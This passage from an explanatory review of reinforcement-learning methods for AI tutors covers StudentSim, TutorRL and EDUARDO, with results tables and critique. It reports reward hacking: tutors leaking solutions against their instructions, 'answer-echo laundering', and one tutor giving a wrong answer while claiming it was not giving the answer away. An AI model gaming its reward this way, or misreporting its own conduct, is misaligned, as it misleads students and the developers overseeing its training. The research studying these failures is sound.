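The fidelity comparison with GPT-5.4 was uneven because StudentSim's input included Maia2's five most likely moves with their probabilities, and GPT-5.4's did not. StudentSim's lead of about 6 points over Maia2 is therefore a better guide to what the new training added than its 28-point lead over GPT-5.4.

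A more basic limitation of the responsiveness score is that it doesn't test whether real players would respond in the same way. Lichess records contain no tutoring, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wrote the guidance using Stockfish's analysis, and no player in the data ever read it. A simulator that always found the best move after guidance would score 100%, even if it was simulating a beginner who often misses the point of a hint. StudentSim does use the content of the guidance. It found the best move 99.6% of the time when the guidance explained the mistake and stated the correction, but 76% of the time when the guidance contained only questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that only controlled studies with real students could show how closely the score tracks what a student would do.

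The results in other subjects also show how difficult it is to simulate students realistically. In English writing, StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 was smaller, at 56% to 51% for fidelity and 64% to 60% for responsiveness. In mathematics, the models had to predict which of up to four options a student had chosen. StudentSim was right 64% of the time and GPT-5.4 61%. But the students had answered 70.6% of these questions correctly, so a predictor that always chose the correct answer would have been right more often than either model.

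### Training a chess tutor on simulated moves

Yang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a tutor model with 8 billion weights. They chose chess because Stockfish can put a number on any move, so the reward doesn't require another language model's opinion of the student's answer. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a position in which a real player made a bad move.
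2. The tutor model, which receives a picture of the board and the player's move, writes guidance.
3. The simulator reads the guidance and chooses a new move.
4. The program looks up Stockfish's evaluations of both moves and calculates the improvement.

The simulator in this loop is the one from the first training stage, so the tutor learns to help a typical player and not a particular one. Chess programs measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The basic reward is

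reward = tanh(improvement / 500)

with the improvement capped at 1,500 centipawns in either direction. The tanh function flattens large values so that a few dramatic positions don't dominate the training. An improvement of 100 centipawns earns 0.20, one of 500 earns 0.76 and one of 1,500 earns almost 1. An illegal move earns −1. For each position the tutor writes four versions of its guidance, and GRPO favours those that led to better moves.

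This basic reward encourages answer leakage. The simulator nearly always finds the best move when the guidance states it, so a tutor could get a higher reward by naming moves than by asking questions. The tutor could also get a good reward for guidance that names the right move but describes the board incorrectly.

The StudentSim version of the reward therefore adds two checks. A style check estimates the probability p that the guidance is Socratic, meaning that it leads the player with questions, and multiplies the reward by exp(−2(1 − p)). A board check estimates the probabilities of six kinds of error, including naming the wrong square or a piece that isn't there, and multiplies the reward by exp(−3e), where e is a weighted average of those probabilities. If p is 0.5 and e is 0.2, the style check alone leaves 37% of the reward, the board check alone leaves 55%, and the two together leave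 20%. Because the checks multiply the reward, they also shrink negative rewards, so guidance that makes the player's move worse gets a smaller penalty if it also misdescribes the board.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second tutor from the same starting point with only the basic reward, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the student.

### Expert ratings of the chess tutors

Eight competitive chess players rated guidance from three tutors without knowing which was which:

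| Tutor | Responses free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim with both checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The raters produced 74 sets of ratings, each covering all three tutors, so the percentages in the first column stand for 56, 53 and 67 responses. The decline with GPT-5.4 is only three responses and could easily be chance. The improvement with StudentSim is eleven responses, and the share also rose, from 70.0% to 93.3%, in the 30 sets from the three strongest players. However, the 74 sets covered only 30 positions, so many of them rate the same guidance as another set.

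Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between the tutors to the reward, which is reasonable because everything else about the training was the same. But the two rewards differed in more than the choice of simulator. The board check penalised many of the errors that the accuracy rating counts. The style check favoured Socratic guidance, and the raters judged personalisation for a student who prefers it. The StudentSim tutor gained most in accuracy and personalisation. Its advantage in the quality of guidance, which neither check measured directly, was much smaller.

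Yang and colleagues argue that the simulator deserves credit for the checks too, because both checks use its internal representation of the guidance, and outsiders can't access GPT-5.4's internal representations. A developer using GPT-5.4 as the student couldn't copy their design exactly, but could add similar checks. The style check learned from a simple text classifier, and the board check from a rule-based chess program and labels supplied by GPT-5.4. The developer could apply all three directly to the tutor. Separating the effects of the simulator and the checks would have required showing raters that tutor too, along with one trained on StudentSim without the checks.

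The rise in accuracy is still the most useful result for developers of tutor models. DPO on predicted answers barely changed the accuracy of the Llama tutor's statements, while a reward that penalised false statements about the board came with a large improvement. Such a check is unusually easy in chess because a program can verify where every piece stands.

Whether anyone would play better chess after reading the guidance is unknown, because the raters were already strong players judging written advice.

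## Rewarding success on the problem just tutored

A reward based on the student's next answer doesn't measure whether the student ever finishes the problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues at ETH Zurich had the simulated student try the same problem again after the conversation ended, and rewarded the tutor model according to how often the answer was right. They released versions of the tutor under the name TutorRL, including *TutorRL-7B-think*, which is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account eth-nlped.

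The student can see the whole conversation when retrying the problem, so the easiest way for a tutor to earn this reward is to give the answer away. The researchers had an AI judge check for leaked answers and subtracted a penalty, λ, from the reward for any conversation it rejected. They trained the tutor with several values of λ to see how the student's success changed as the tutor gave away fewer answers.

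### The conversation and the retest

The tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot with 7 billion weights. It was trained on problems from a set of 10,000, each with a single numerical answer. The simulated student was Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights did not change during training. Working alone, the student solved 25% of the problems and the tutor 66%. The tutor received each problem without its solution, so it sometimes had to teach a problem that it would have got wrong itself.

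The student opens half of the conversations with an attempt at the problem, and the tutor opens the other half. They exchange at most 16 messages, though the tutor can stop sooner. The student model then receives the transcript and writes a complete solution eight separate times. A program compares the final answers with the key, and the solve rate is the share that match.

The judge, a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights, also reads the transcript. It gives two verdicts on answer leakage and two on helpfulness, with separate instructions for each topic, and the conversation is rejected if any of the four verdicts is a rejection. The leakage instructions let the tutor confirm correct reasoning, correct mistakes and explain a point again if the student doesn't follow. They forbid it to state the answer at the start or to walk through the solution without involving the student. The helpfulness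 instructions are mostly about style. The tutor's messages should be short, natural and in English, and the student should do most of the talking.

Neither set of instructions requires the judge to check whether the tutor's statements are true, and the judge has no solution to compare them with. In practice, a false statement reduces the tutor's reward only if it lowers the solve rate.

The method needs no human ratings and is cheap by the standards of the field. One training run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost an estimated $400.

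### The price of a leak

The reward for a conversation is

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if the judge rejects the conversation, 0 if it accepts)

The examples here leave out the program's adjustments for format, such as a bonus of 0.1 for ending a conversation before the limit.

Suppose the tutor can either tell the student the answer or give hints. Telling leads to a solve rate of 0.9, but the judge rejects the conversation. Hinting leads to a solve rate of 0.5, and the judge accepts the conversation. The reward is 0.9 − λ for telling and 0.5 for hinting, so telling earns more when λ is below 0.4. With λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.4 and training moves the tutor towards hints. In general, a rejected conversation earns more than an accepted one only if its solve rate is higher by more than λ.

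Raising λ above 1 may seem pointless, since every accepted conversation then already earns more than every rejected one. But GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread, so a larger penalty still changes the result. Take four conversations. The tutor tells the answer in two of them (solve rate 0.9), gives good hints in one (0.7) and gives weaker hints in one (0.5). The advantages are:

| λ | Good hints | Weaker hints | Telling (each) |
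|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −1.51 | +0.90 |
| 0.5 | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 1.5 | +1.16 | +0.83 | −0.99 |

With λ = 0.5, training encourages only the good hints. With λ = 1.5, the weaker hints get about 70% as much encouragement as the good ones, because the gap between accepted and rejected conversations outweighs the difference in how well the hints worked. This may be one reason heavily penalised tutors help the student less.

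The penalty also has no effect when the judge rejects every conversation about a problem. Subtracting the same number from all the rewards leaves their differences unchanged, so the update favours the conversation with the highest solve rate, which may well be the one in which the tutor gave away the most.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which they call "hard". Every rejected conversation earns −λ, whatever its solve rate.

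### Solve rate against leakage

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems. Google's Gemma 3 27B served as an independent judge of leaks. The gain in this table is the student's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before, in percentage points.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
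| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| TutorRL, hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| TutorRL, hard, without the solve-rate term | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |
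| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leaks, even though the tutor's instructions still prohibited revealing the answer. In one conversation, the tutor worked through the entire problem in its opening message. The 36.2-point gain takes the student from about 25% to about 61%, close to the 66% the tutor model achieves alone, which is roughly what one would expect if the student mostly copied.

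A moderate penalty removed most of the leaks and only slightly reduced the gain. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut leakage by 64 points and the gain by 5. Raising it further to 1.5 cut leakage by another 20 points and the gain by another 10.

Every version with λ between 0.5 and 1.5 also beat the untrained model on both measures: the student solved more problems and the tutor leaked less. The MathTutorBench pedagogy score rose from −0.2 to 4.4 at λ = 1.5. However, the measured leak rate depends on the judge. *The Assistance Dilemma* later retested a TutorRL model with another judge and found leaks in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for its base model.

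The version with λ = 1.0 did worse on both measures than the versions with the next lower and higher values, probably because of differences between training runs. Small gaps between neighbouring rows are therefore weak evidence that λ made a difference.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers collected conversations by the untrained tutor, kept about 14,000 samples that the judge had accepted, and trained the model to imitate them. The resulting model helped the student slightly less than the untrained model did and leaked slightly more. A version of DPO trained on pairs of better and worse whole conversations did better on solve rate, with a gain of 16.4 points, but also leaked more than the untrained model, at 35.6%. Reinforcement learning had the advantage of training on the tutor's own latest conversations, including the new kinds of leak that appeared as the tutor changed.

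The version without the solve-rate term learned only from the judge. It leaked very little, but the student gained less than with the untrained model. The solve-rate term makes the tutor's questions useful, because a tutor can satisfy the judge with short, polite questions that don't help the student.

LearnLM leaked even less but barely helped. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may penalise leaks too heavily to help a student who needs direct guidance. This fits complaints from Google's own tests that LearnLM sometimes held back for too long. But the comparison favours TutorRL, which, unlike LearnLM, had been trained through thousands of conversations with this particular simulated student.

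### A model conversation with a wrong answer

The paper prints one conversation with the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. The problem is to find the answer a student would have got on a calculator by pressing the x² key, as intended, instead of √x, which gave 9. The number entered was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561.

The tutor correctly led the simulated student to find that the number entered was 81. It then announced that 81 was also the answer to the problem, added "we're not giving the answer away", and asked for the answer. The student repeated 81, and the tutor praised it for working this out on its own.

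The tutor gave a wrong answer and praised the student for copying it. For contrast, the paper prints a conversation in which DeepSeek-V3 solved the same problem for the student, which was poor teaching but reached the correct answer, 6,561. The first conversation shows how a tutor can appear to guide a student, with short messages and plenty of questions, while teaching something false, though one example can't show how often this happens. The solve-rate term would have penalized that conversation, because a student who ends up with 81 fails the retest, but nothing in the judge's instructions would have done so.

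### Choosing a value for λ

The table rules out some settings, such as λ = 1.0 in these runs, but it can't show which of the others is best. The remaining settings form a Pareto frontier, where improving on one measure means doing worse on the other.

The best value of λ depends on what the teaching is for. If someone needs a correct answer tonight and will never see such a problem again, a high solve rate matters most and a leak does little harm. A school preparing students for an exam without AI has good reason to accept a lower solve rate in practice if students do more of the reasoning. It could decide how much lower by comparing exam results for students taught at each value of λ, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have only the solve rate and the leakage rate. Both are proxies, and neither measures how many marks a student later loses because of a leak.

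A single λ also applies the same trade-off to every student at every moment. *The Assistance Dilemma* takes its title from Koedinger and Aleven's name for the underlying problem of giving enough help to keep the student from struggling, but not so much that the tutor does the work. The right amount of help can change within one lesson. For Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a test built on transcripts from a US tutoring programme, experienced mathematics teachers marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to reason further. TutorRL's judge can allow for some of these differences, because it may accept a fuller explanation for a student who is lost. But it gives one verdict on the whole conversation, so the reward can't distinguish a well-timed explanation from one that came two messages too early.

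### Whether the tutor could still do mathematics

Training a model to ask questions could make it worse at answering them, so the researchers tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects; GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. In one version, the tutor could also write notes that the student didn't see before writing each message.

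| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| TutorRL, hard, λ = 1.0 | 77.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |
| The same with private notes | 77.1% | 85.3% | 76.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.3% | 79.5% | 66.0% |

TutorRL mostly kept its own ability to solve problems. Its score on MATH500 fell by 1.8 points, or nine problems, while the version with notes gained seven problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 47 fewer problems on the same test and scored more than 7 points lower on GSM8K.

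Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better than imitation does. That may be right, but they used a learning rate (the number that scales each update) 40 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. The conversation-level DPO model, which had the lowest learning rate, lost nothing on any of the three tests. Reinforcement learning may have preserved the model's mathematical ability partly by changing the model less.

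They also ran these three tests only on the hard version. They tested the versions with an ordinary penalty on MathTutorBench, where the results were less reassuring. Problem-solving accuracy fell from 87% to 79% with λ = 0.75, the setting the paper calls balanced, and to 83% with λ = 1.25. It hardly changed with λ = 0, at 86%.

These tests show little evidence that the tutor became more accurate. The version with notes improved on MATH500 but got worse on MMLU and GSM8K, and the tutor hardly got better at handling students' mistakes. On MathTutorBench's test of locating a mistake, where a perfect score is 1, its score fell from 0.39 to 0.36 with λ = 0.75. On the test of correcting a mistake, the untrained model succeeded 4% of the time and the trained versions between 4% and 7%. Supervised fine-tuning did better on both tests, with 0.45 and 10%. A tutor that can't find the error can still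 ask the student to check each step, which was apparently often enough with this student.

### A retest with the notes open

The student model retakes the problem immediately after the conversation with the full transcript available, like a human student retaking a question with the tutor's notes on the desk. Its weights never change, so without the transcript it goes back to solving 25% of the problems. The solve rate therefore measures how useful the transcript is to Llama, not what Llama has learned. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

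The tutor also trained with only one simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, so what it learned may not work on people. The simulated student makes its own mathematical mistakes, but its behavior in conversation comes from a prompt to act like a student and let the teacher guide it. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), even a model prompted with a "cheat sheet" about the conversation did no better on most measures than much smaller models fine-tuned to imitate students. A cooperative student that answers every question may make a tutor that patiently asks questions look more effective than it would be with a bored teenager.

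In their review, Adak and colleagues describe the judge and the simulated student as "part of the method, not a neutral instrument". Changing either could change which λ looks best. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test the tutor with human students, and they advise safeguards and proper user testing before anyone deploys it.

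## Rewarding success on a new problem

TutorRL's simulated student could see the tutor's messages when it retook the tutored problem, so the tutor could raise its reward by giving away the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma*, published in October 2026 by Jakub Macina, Manu Kapur and Mrinmaya Sachan, introduces a method called EDUARDO, in which the student has to solve a new problem and can reread only what it wrote itself. Macina and Sachan had also worked on TutorRL. The three researchers used EDUARDO to train tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion weights.

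LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a wiki entry on how much help to give students, describes drawbacks to both giving and withholding help. Students who get little help have to build the knowledge themselves, but they may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. A lot of help gives them information they wouldn't have come up with alone, but they may engage less or form no lasting memory of it. TutorRL left the balance to the developer, who had to pick a penalty λ for leaked answers. The EDUARDO researchers argue that a better test of learning removes the need to set this balance.

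### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite thousands of mathematics problems with different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure. Teachers and psychologists call success on such a problem near transfer. In one pair, the original problem states that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1, which is 8. In the new problem, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Both are easy for a student who notices that the equation gives the combined value of the expression's first two terms.

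Gemini solved each new problem in a fresh session without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the problem only if the two answers matched. They also had the student model attempt each problem 16 times without tutoring. They rejected problems that the student solved more than 75% of the time, or whose difficulty was far from the original's. This left 8,671 pairs.

Some pairs are very similar. In one, the student has to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. The first number is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and the second is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so a student who wrote down the factors of the first can reuse four of the five.

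As in TutorRL, the student is Llama 3.1 8B and its weights never change. The student opens the conversation with its first thoughts, and the tutor, which doesn't receive the solution, can send up to 11 messages. A program then replaces each tutor message with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's messages. The student attempts the new problem 16 times with this transcript in its context.

A solution that the tutor states therefore disappears before the test, and can help only if the student has written some of it down. A tutor can get around this by telling the student what to write. During development, the researchers saw tutors give the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". Dictating a method may still work very well on a new problem, where the old answer is useless.

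### Two pass-or-fail gates

The researchers also required every conversation to pass two checks, which they call gates. An AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, voted three times on each gate, and the majority decided.

The correctness gate fails a conversation if the tutor makes a false mathematical statement, confirms a wrong step, rejects a right one or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. It also covers some faults that have little to do with accuracy, such as garbled messages and asking the student to repeat the tutor's words. Unlike TutorRL's judge, the judge here has the correct answer, so it would have had good reason to fail the calculator conversation in which a TutorRL tutor praised the student for answering 81 instead of 6,561.

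The leakage gate fails a conversation if the tutor does any of the following:

- gives the final answer before the student has reached it;
- names the key method or formula before the student has attempted anything;
- lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic.

The judge treats a hint as a statement even when the tutor phrases it as a question. A tutor that asks "what do you get when you factor out x?" has already chosen the key step for the student.

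A conversation that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2, however well the student does afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried a similar rule in the "hard" version of TutorRL, so the main additions are the correctness check and the new way of measuring learning.

### The normalised gain

If a conversation passes both gates, its reward depends on the student's solve rate on the new problem before and after tutoring:

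gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the student has gained 0.25 out of a possible 0.75, so the result is 0.33. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 gives 0.50, because the same improvement is half of what the student had left to gain. If the solve rate falls, the program uses the plain difference, so a drop from 0.25 to 0.10 gives −0.15. *Sherpa* (2026) describes another method that trains tutor models on students' improvement.

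The program then reduces positive gains if the tutor was long-winded. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens, and the tutor's private reasoning before it has 512. If every message ran to 300 tokens, twice the budget, the gain of 0.33 would shrink to about 0.17. The program weights this discount by length, so a tutor can't offset a long lecture with a few very short messages.

The rest of the training resembles GRPO. The tutor holds 16 conversations about each problem, and the update favours those with higher rewards. If all 16 fail a gate, each gets −0.2 and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

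### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part of the recipe contributed, the researchers trained the 4-billion-weight tutor once with the full recipe and three times with one part missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged all four tutors on 494 new problems. The last column comes from a separate test, in which MathTutorBench's scorer compared the tutor's reply with a human teacher's at the midpoint of 500 MathDial conversations.

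| Version | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with a leak | Teaching quality (1–5) | Wins against human teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Without the new problem (retest on the old one) | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 | 65% |

Students' gains on the new problem were almost identical with and without the gates, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily. Without the gates, though, the tutor gave away the solution in about twice as many conversations.

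Going back to the old problem also increased leaks, even though both gates were still in place. This is probably because a leaked answer could again help the student pass the retest. If the student repeats the answer in its own message, the answer is still visible after the hiding step, and the student can use it.

The results for the version without hiding are hard to interpret. In 27% of its turns, the tutor used up its token limit on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message. Another limit cut short 40% of its conversations. An empty message can't leak anything, so the 13% leak rate is too low by an unknown amount and isn't evidence that hiding the tutor's words makes leaks more common. The effect of hiding, the most unusual part of EDUARDO, is therefore less certain than the effects of the other parts.

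The results for human conversations from Eedi are more mixed than those for MathDial. Without the gates, the tutor beat the human teacher in 74% of cases, slightly more than the full recipe's 72%, but its average score was lower. The gates clearly reduced leaks, but they didn't improve every measure of teaching.

### Why telling cost nothing

The new problem and the hidden messages were meant to make giving away the answer pointless, and they largely did. But training discourages a behaviour only when it receives a lower reward than the alternatives. Suppose a student's solve rate on the new problem starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.43 whether the tutor asks questions or gives the solution away. Both conversations receive a gain of 0.24, so the update does not favour asking questions. With the gates, the conversation with the leak receives −0.2, and the update moves the tutor towards questions.

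This is close to what happened. The student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it had worked out the answer or copied it. Much of the gain seems to have come from the student's own attempts. The student still gained 0.14 with an untrained 7-billion-parameter chatbot that leaked the answer in 93% of conversations, and 0.10 with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, 70% of whose messages reached the student empty.

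The formula slightly inflates the average gain because it scales up increases in the solve rate but not decreases. With 16 attempts and a true solve rate of 0.5 both before and after, chance alone would give an average gain of about 0.05.

Telling a person the solution can also harm them, because someone who copies it gets less practice. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who had used a plain chatbot did worse afterwards than students who had never had one. Llama's weights don't change during a conversation, so copying doesn't deprive it of practice, and a copied solution is as useful to it later as one it worked out. Hiding the tutor's messages removes much of the benefit of telling, but the measurement still doesn't capture the harm. The researchers had to account for that separately, using a judge's opinion of what counts as giving too much away.

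The gates are still easier to use than λ. When telling doesn't raise the gain, the developer has no trade-off to tune. The same settings also worked for all four model sizes.

### TutorRL under a different judge

The researchers also ran a released TutorRL model through their test. It leaked in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for its base, the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the original tests, the chatbot leaked in 29% of conversations, and most versions trained with a penalty leaked in 5% to 25%.

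The chatbot's weights were the same in both tests, so its jump from 29% to 93% must come from the way the researchers tested it. The results therefore don't show that TutorRL's leaks had been undercounted by 60 points or more. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used Gemma 3 27B as the judge, with instructions that let a tutor explain a point further if the student was stuck. The new judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and EDUARDO's definition of a leak is much stricter. The tutor's instructions were also different, and conversations could be longer. The model card, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, doesn't give the λ used for the released model, so that model's original leak rate is also uncertain.

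The fair comparison is between the two models in the new test, where TutorRL still leaked less than its base (95% intervals of 79% to 86% against 91% to 95%). But the reduction is small, so much of the restraint TutorRL learned may have been specific to its own judge and instructions.

In the same test, TutorRL's training apparently didn't help the student with new problems. The gain on the new problem was 0.13 with TutorRL and 0.14 with its base model. On the tutored problem, with the tutor's words still hidden, TutorRL was slightly ahead, at 0.22 against 0.18, but the intervals overlap. This is roughly what one would expect, since TutorRL was rewarded for success on the tutored problem.

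### The 27-billion-weight tutor

The largest EDUARDO tutor started from Qwen3.8-27B, which was already a good tutor. The correctness marks in this table come from Gemini 3.1 Pro and also reflect whether the language suited the student. MathTutorBench's scorer determined the wins.

| Measure | Before training | After EDUARDO |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the new problem | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Dialogues with a leak | 9% | 9% |
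| Correctness, whole dialogues (1–5) | 4.77 | 4.56 |
| Wins against human teachers, MathDial | 82.4% | 89.2% |
| Correctness, MathDial (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.15 |
| Wins against human teachers, Eedi | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Correctness, Eedi (1–5) | 4.50 | 4.45 |

On MathDial, the trained tutor won more often than any other tutor in the comparison, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won 74.6% of the time. But on the Eedi conversations, it did slightly worse than its base model. Leaks didn't change. The large reduction in leaks came at 14 billion weights, where training cut the share of conversations with a leak from 98% to 32%. The trained 4-billion-weight tutor still leaked in 31% of conversations, and the 9-billion-weight one in 25%.

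The 27-billion-weight tutor's statements showed no sign of becoming more accurate. Its correctness mark barely changed on MathDial (up 0.03) and Eedi (down 0.05), and fell by 0.21 for whole dialogues. This is surprising because the method fails any conversation containing a false statement. The base model may already have made few mistakes for the gate to catch, and the lower mark may partly reflect the level of language. Smaller tutors had more room to improve. On MathDial, the correctness mark rose from 2.90 to 3.79 at 4 billion weights and from 3.17 to 3.90 at 9 billion, though it fell from 3.84 to 3.69 at 14 billion.

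On the full MathTutorBench, the 27-billion-parameter tutor averaged 0.79 across tests of teaching and of understanding students' work, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.80. Its own problem-solving accuracy stayed the same after training. The trained tutor also reasoned less before each message, using 289 tokens on MathDial compared with 501 for the base model, partly because the reward discourages very long reasoning. Students would therefore wait less for a reply.

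The three researchers helped create MathTutorBench, whose scorer was trained to score probing questions higher than pieces of the solution. They didn't use the scorer in training, but EDUARDO's leakage gate also pushes the tutor toward questions and away from pieces of the solution. A higher win rate is therefore partly a sign that the gate worked.

### TutorMoments

A tutor that always asks questions may do well on such a scorer even when the student needs an explanation. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues designed TutorMoments to test whether a tutor gives the kind of help the student needs at that moment. They started with 462 transcripts of one-to-one sessions with students in grades 2 to 7. In some of these, teachers marked more than 1,500 moments for either scaffolding (making the work more accessible) or pushing for rigour (demanding more thinking).

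The test replays one of these moments. A language model reads the real session up to that point and takes over as the tutor for three messages, while another model plays the student. An AI judge then decides whether the tutor scaffolded or pushed for rigour where the teachers had recommended it, and whether it helped too much. GPT-5.5 pushed for rigour in 4.6% of the moments that called for it when it was told only to use what it knew about great tutoring, and in 53.1% when the instructions explained the trade-off. Human tutors did so in 18.2%, but the teachers had looked for moments that could have gone better, so this isn't a fair measure of human tutoring in general.

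The EDUARDO researchers ran 100 of these moments with a different simulated student and judge. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tutor and instructions | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoids too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EDUARDO-27B, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
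| Qwen3.8-27B, trade-off explained | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B, trade-off explained | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, trade-off explained | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, trade-off explained | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With plain instructions, EDUARDO did much better than its base model and about as well as the best commercial models. Its leads over Gemini 3.5 Flash in scaffolding and avoiding too much help are only 0.02 and 0.01, far too small to matter with 100 moments. Once the instructions explained the trade-off, Claude and Gemini moved well ahead of EDUARDO on rigour. Explaining the trade-off to the untrained base model achieved about as much as training did, with more rigour and slightly less scaffolding. Training is still useful for a product whose users will only type "help me with this".

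These scores can't be compared with those from Zhang and colleagues' original test. With plain instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.208 for rigour in that test and 0.48 in this one, probably because this one used a new student and judge. Rigour is also hard for judges to recognise. The original judge identified only 55% of the pushes for rigour that teachers had described.

Another weakness is that a tutor can scaffold and push for rigour in the same replay without losing marks, so one that always asks a leading question and then "why?" could score well without adapting to anyone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much a tutor's behaviour differed between the two kinds of moment, but the comparison with EDUARDO uses only the three scores in the table.

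### Moves the tutor gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues also sorted tutors' actions into 13 types, or moves. With plain instructions, these shares changed between Qwen3.8-27B and the EDUARDO tutor built from it:

| Move | Before training | After EDUARDO |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
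| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The two moves whose shares fell most are the ones the leakage gate penalises. The share of asking for justification more than doubled, although no part of the reward is specifically for it. A plausible reason is that the student can use only its own writing in the hidden-message test, so a tutor benefits from getting the student to write out its reasoning.

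In one example, the student has to say whether the arithmetic sequence is Katie's, which adds 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubles. The base model explained that Katie's was arithmetic because it kept adding 2, and told the student which option to check. EDUARDO instead asked for the key difference between the sequences, and the student gave the explanation.

The tutor's instructions during training came close to recommending this move, because they included the claim that students remember best what they "put into their own words". The researchers still describe the move as a discovery by the training process. They also didn't compare moves across the four versions of the 4-billion-weight tutor, so the link to the hidden messages is a reasonable guess.

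The rise in guiding questions is less clearly an improvement. In this classification, they are leading questions that funnel the student towards a particular answer without asking for a justification. Zhang and colleagues found that they made up 10.2% of human tutors' moves, about a quarter of EDUARDO's share, although a different model classified those moves. The tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on predicted answers also began asking smaller questions.

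The tutor also stopped handing problems over to the student to do alone, a useful move whose share fell to 0% during training. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help as a student improves, and Ai2 reports that human tutors step back far more often than models do. The benefit usually comes several problems later, but an EDUARDO conversation covers a single problem and the reward is given straight after it, too early to include that benefit. To reward stepping back, a developer would have to let the tutor work through a series of problems with the same student and test the student at the end.

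### One run and one simulated student

The researchers trained each of the four 4-billion-weight versions once and tested one saved copy of each. The 95% intervals account for chance in the choice of test problems but not in training. The uneven results for neighbouring TutorRL penalties suggest that chance in training can matter too. The 30-point difference made by the gates is large enough that it would probably appear again if the training were repeated, but the 16-point difference made by the new problem is less certain to reappear.

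All the EDUARDO tutors also practised with the same Llama student, which lacks human moods and human limits on memory, so they may have learned to correct Llama's particular mistakes. The near-transfer test covers only mathematics and comes immediately after the conversation. Because the reward does not depend on how the student feels, encouragement remained as rare as in the base model. A bored or anxious child might stop answering a tutor that asks a question in nearly every message.

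The researchers didn't test EDUARDO with human students. They released the trained tutors and the problem pairs, so someone else could give one class EDUARDO-27B and another Qwen3.8-27B, then set both classes new problems a week later with no tutor.

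## Choosing exercises by reinforcement learning: a trial in Taipei

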